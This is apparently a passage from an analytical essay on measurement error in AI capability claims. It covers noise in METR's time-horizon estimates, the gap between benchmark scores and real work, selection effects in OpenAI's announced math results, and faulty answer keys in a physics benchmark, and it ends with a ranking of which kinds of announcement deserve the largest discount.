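An increase in the number of competing models could make the inflation grow, but only slightly. METR's 95% intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling. If the number of equally good leading models rose from three to ten, the expected overestimate for the top scorer would grow by 0.35 doublings, a factor of 1.28. If this happened over 20 months, a true doubling time of 3.8 months would be measured as 3.6 months. This calculation probably overstates the effect, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for all the models.

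A shortage of hard tasks is a more serious problem. METR's March 2026 analysis found that task lengths are very noisy. About 80% of individual human completion times are within a factor of three of the true length, and when METR's researchers estimate a length without a usable human time, about 80% of their estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are therefore more likely to have overstated lengths, which is the winner's curse applied to tasks instead of models. A model that solves half of the tasks recorded as 12 hours long may be solving tasks that take people eight hours.

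METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, which implies 1.57-fold inflation. This figure is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. A simpler correction, which capped all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

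The noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so the inflation grew as models approached the end of the task set. This makes the latest jump in a series especially unreliable. Measured horizons rose from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If only the second figure was inflated, by a factor of 1.57, the real increase was about 1.5-fold instead of 2.4-fold.

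METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer tasks. These should reduce the inflation in current models' measured time horizons until those horizons approach the length of the longest new tasks.

Two outside analyses suggest that the growth is real. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although one type of systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the recorded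 times for long tasks would be shorter than an average tester's, and horizons would be growing faster than measured.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Current models are well past the 30-minute mark, so this easier range cannot have inflated the recent growth in their time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

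Even an accurate record of past growth doesn't show how long that growth will continue. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four trend shapes to data from METR's earlier task set. They fit the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

### The larger gap between benchmarks and work

The gap between benchmark results and ordinary work is much larger. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons at 80% success and found that those inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own work, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap would equal about 18 months of progress, but Naam finds that the gap is widening.

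Luck in picking the best model could not produce a gap of this size. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas much office work depends on context and judgment. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people assess the whole result than when it is scored automatically. Retesting the same models on new benchmark tasks of the same kind would not remove this gap.

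Two small tests also found AI models falling short at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of the institute's capabilities index, met the standard expected of an employee. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. These results limit what one can infer from a high benchmark score, but they don't imply that the score was lucky.

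### Proofs and the success rate behind them

A computer-checked proof has no measurement noise. A program such as Lean verifies every step and would give the same result if run again. A proof picked from a thousand attempts is therefore just as correct as one found on the first try. But reporting only the successful attempt can still give a false impression of how often the model succeeds.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a selection of ten results on long-standing open problems. The proofs would be equally valid whether the ten successes came from 20 attempted problems or 2,000.

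The company's next large release lets us roughly estimate a success rate. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 6, 2026) announced results from an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that there were 722 manuscripts in 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made progress on 9.3% of the problems. Dividing manuscripts by problems would give 18%, but that counts some problems more than once.

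With 4,000 problems, the sampling error in this rate is only about half a percentage point, but other uncertainties are larger. The count includes partial progress, and the rate depends on which problems OpenAI chose. OpenAI also cautions that results without a computer-checked proof may contain errors (Chen 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). If a tenth of the 372 groups were wrong, the rate would fall from 9.3% to 8.4%.

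The number of attempts at each problem also matters. A model that seldom solves a problem in one attempt may still solve it at least once in a hundred. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so repeated attempts probably explain little of the 9.3%. Repetition is also legitimate in mathematics because the proof checker discards the failures, so a low success rate means each proof takes more compute but is no less reliable.

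Selection can also make the solved problems seem harder than they were. Mathematicians can only guess how difficult an open problem is, and a model is more likely to solve the ones whose difficulty they overestimated. Someone who saw only the 372 successes would therefore overestimate the difficulty of the problems the model can usually solve. To correct this, they would also need to consider the roughly 3,600 problems without a reported result.

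### Errors that hide progress

Public measurements can also make the frontier look weaker than it is, because they often leave out the strongest models, which companies have not released. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes an internal model whose training began on August 28, 2026. By September 21 it had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a company whose internal model is three months ahead has a horizon 1.8 times as long as the best public one. This would more than offset 1.5-fold inflation in the public figure.

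Evaluators may also fail to draw out a model's full ability. For example, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that was easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The agents used ordinary consumer harnesses, and specialised ones might have improved their results. Claude Opus 5.5 failed one problem because it repeatedly hit its answer-length limit, but it solved the same problem without web access.

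Faulty answer keys can lower scores too. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right with web access, but Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong. They then consulted the experts who had written the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, all of the disputed answers turned out to be right. If three of 50 reference answers are wrong, a perfect agent scores 94%, and the test cannot measure any improvement beyond that.

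Checking only the answers marked wrong can introduce its own bias, because it misses wrong answers that match a wrong answer key. The answers here were hard-to-guess numbers, so such matches should be rare unless the agent and the expert made the same mistake.

The evidence that GPT-6 Astra is highly capable is much stronger than the evidence that it is better than Opus 5.5. Astra solved 49 of 50 problems, which gives a 95% interval from 89% to almost 100%. Opus 5.5 solved 46, all of which Astra also solved, so the two agents differed on only three problems. If each difference were equally likely to favor either agent, all three would favor Astra one time in eight. Without web access, both agents solved 46.

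The time-horizon curve can also underestimate a model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes, because its failure on every task lasting two to four hours pulled the curve down. Horizons can also come out too low because METR calculates task lengths from successful human attempts only, so a task that many people failed can look too short. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, accounting for the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, nearly as much as METR's noise correction lowered them for Opus 4.6.

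METR also describes an error in the opposite direction. Its human testers know less about the projects than people who work on them every day, so the recorded times are probably longer than those people would need. The errors may not cancel, but we have no good reason to assume that every correction would lower the estimate of frontier ability.

### Which announcements deserve the largest discount

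This ranking orders announcements by the share of the claimed advance that selection and unfair comparisons are likely to explain, largest first. It does not cover the gap between benchmark tasks and ordinary work.

1. A developer's best score on a few dozen test items, measured on the same items that the developer used to choose the winner. The noise is large, the number of attempts is often unknown, and nearly all of the gain can vanish, as it did in some of Hu and Tang's tests with 16 items.
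2. A new record that beats the old one by less than a point. Luck can account for the entire lead, but the score itself needs only a small correction. A model that scored 79% on 500 tasks is still likely to be close to 78%, even if it is no better than the model it displaced.
3. A training method that its developers describe as far more efficient than the standard one. Luck usually plays a small part, but much of the advantage can disappear once someone tunes the rival method as carefully, as Wen and colleagues found for optimizers.
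4. A claim that progress has recently accelerated. It depends on the difference between two growth rates, and the recent rate often rests on a few models near the limit of what the tests can measure.
5. The time horizon of a single new model near the end of the task set. METR's correction for Opus 4.6 suggests a discount of about a third, with a wide margin of error. A model in the middle of the range needs much less.
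6. A rise of ten points or more on several hundred tasks, or a growth trend covering many models. Luck probably explains less than a tenth of either. Leaked tasks are a greater concern for the rise in scores, and a shortage of hard tasks is a greater concern for the trend.
7. A computer-checked proof of a stated theorem. The result needs no discount for selection, however many attempts came before it. A claim about how reliably the model can produce such proofs does, unless the developer also discloses how many problems it tried and how many attempts it made at each.
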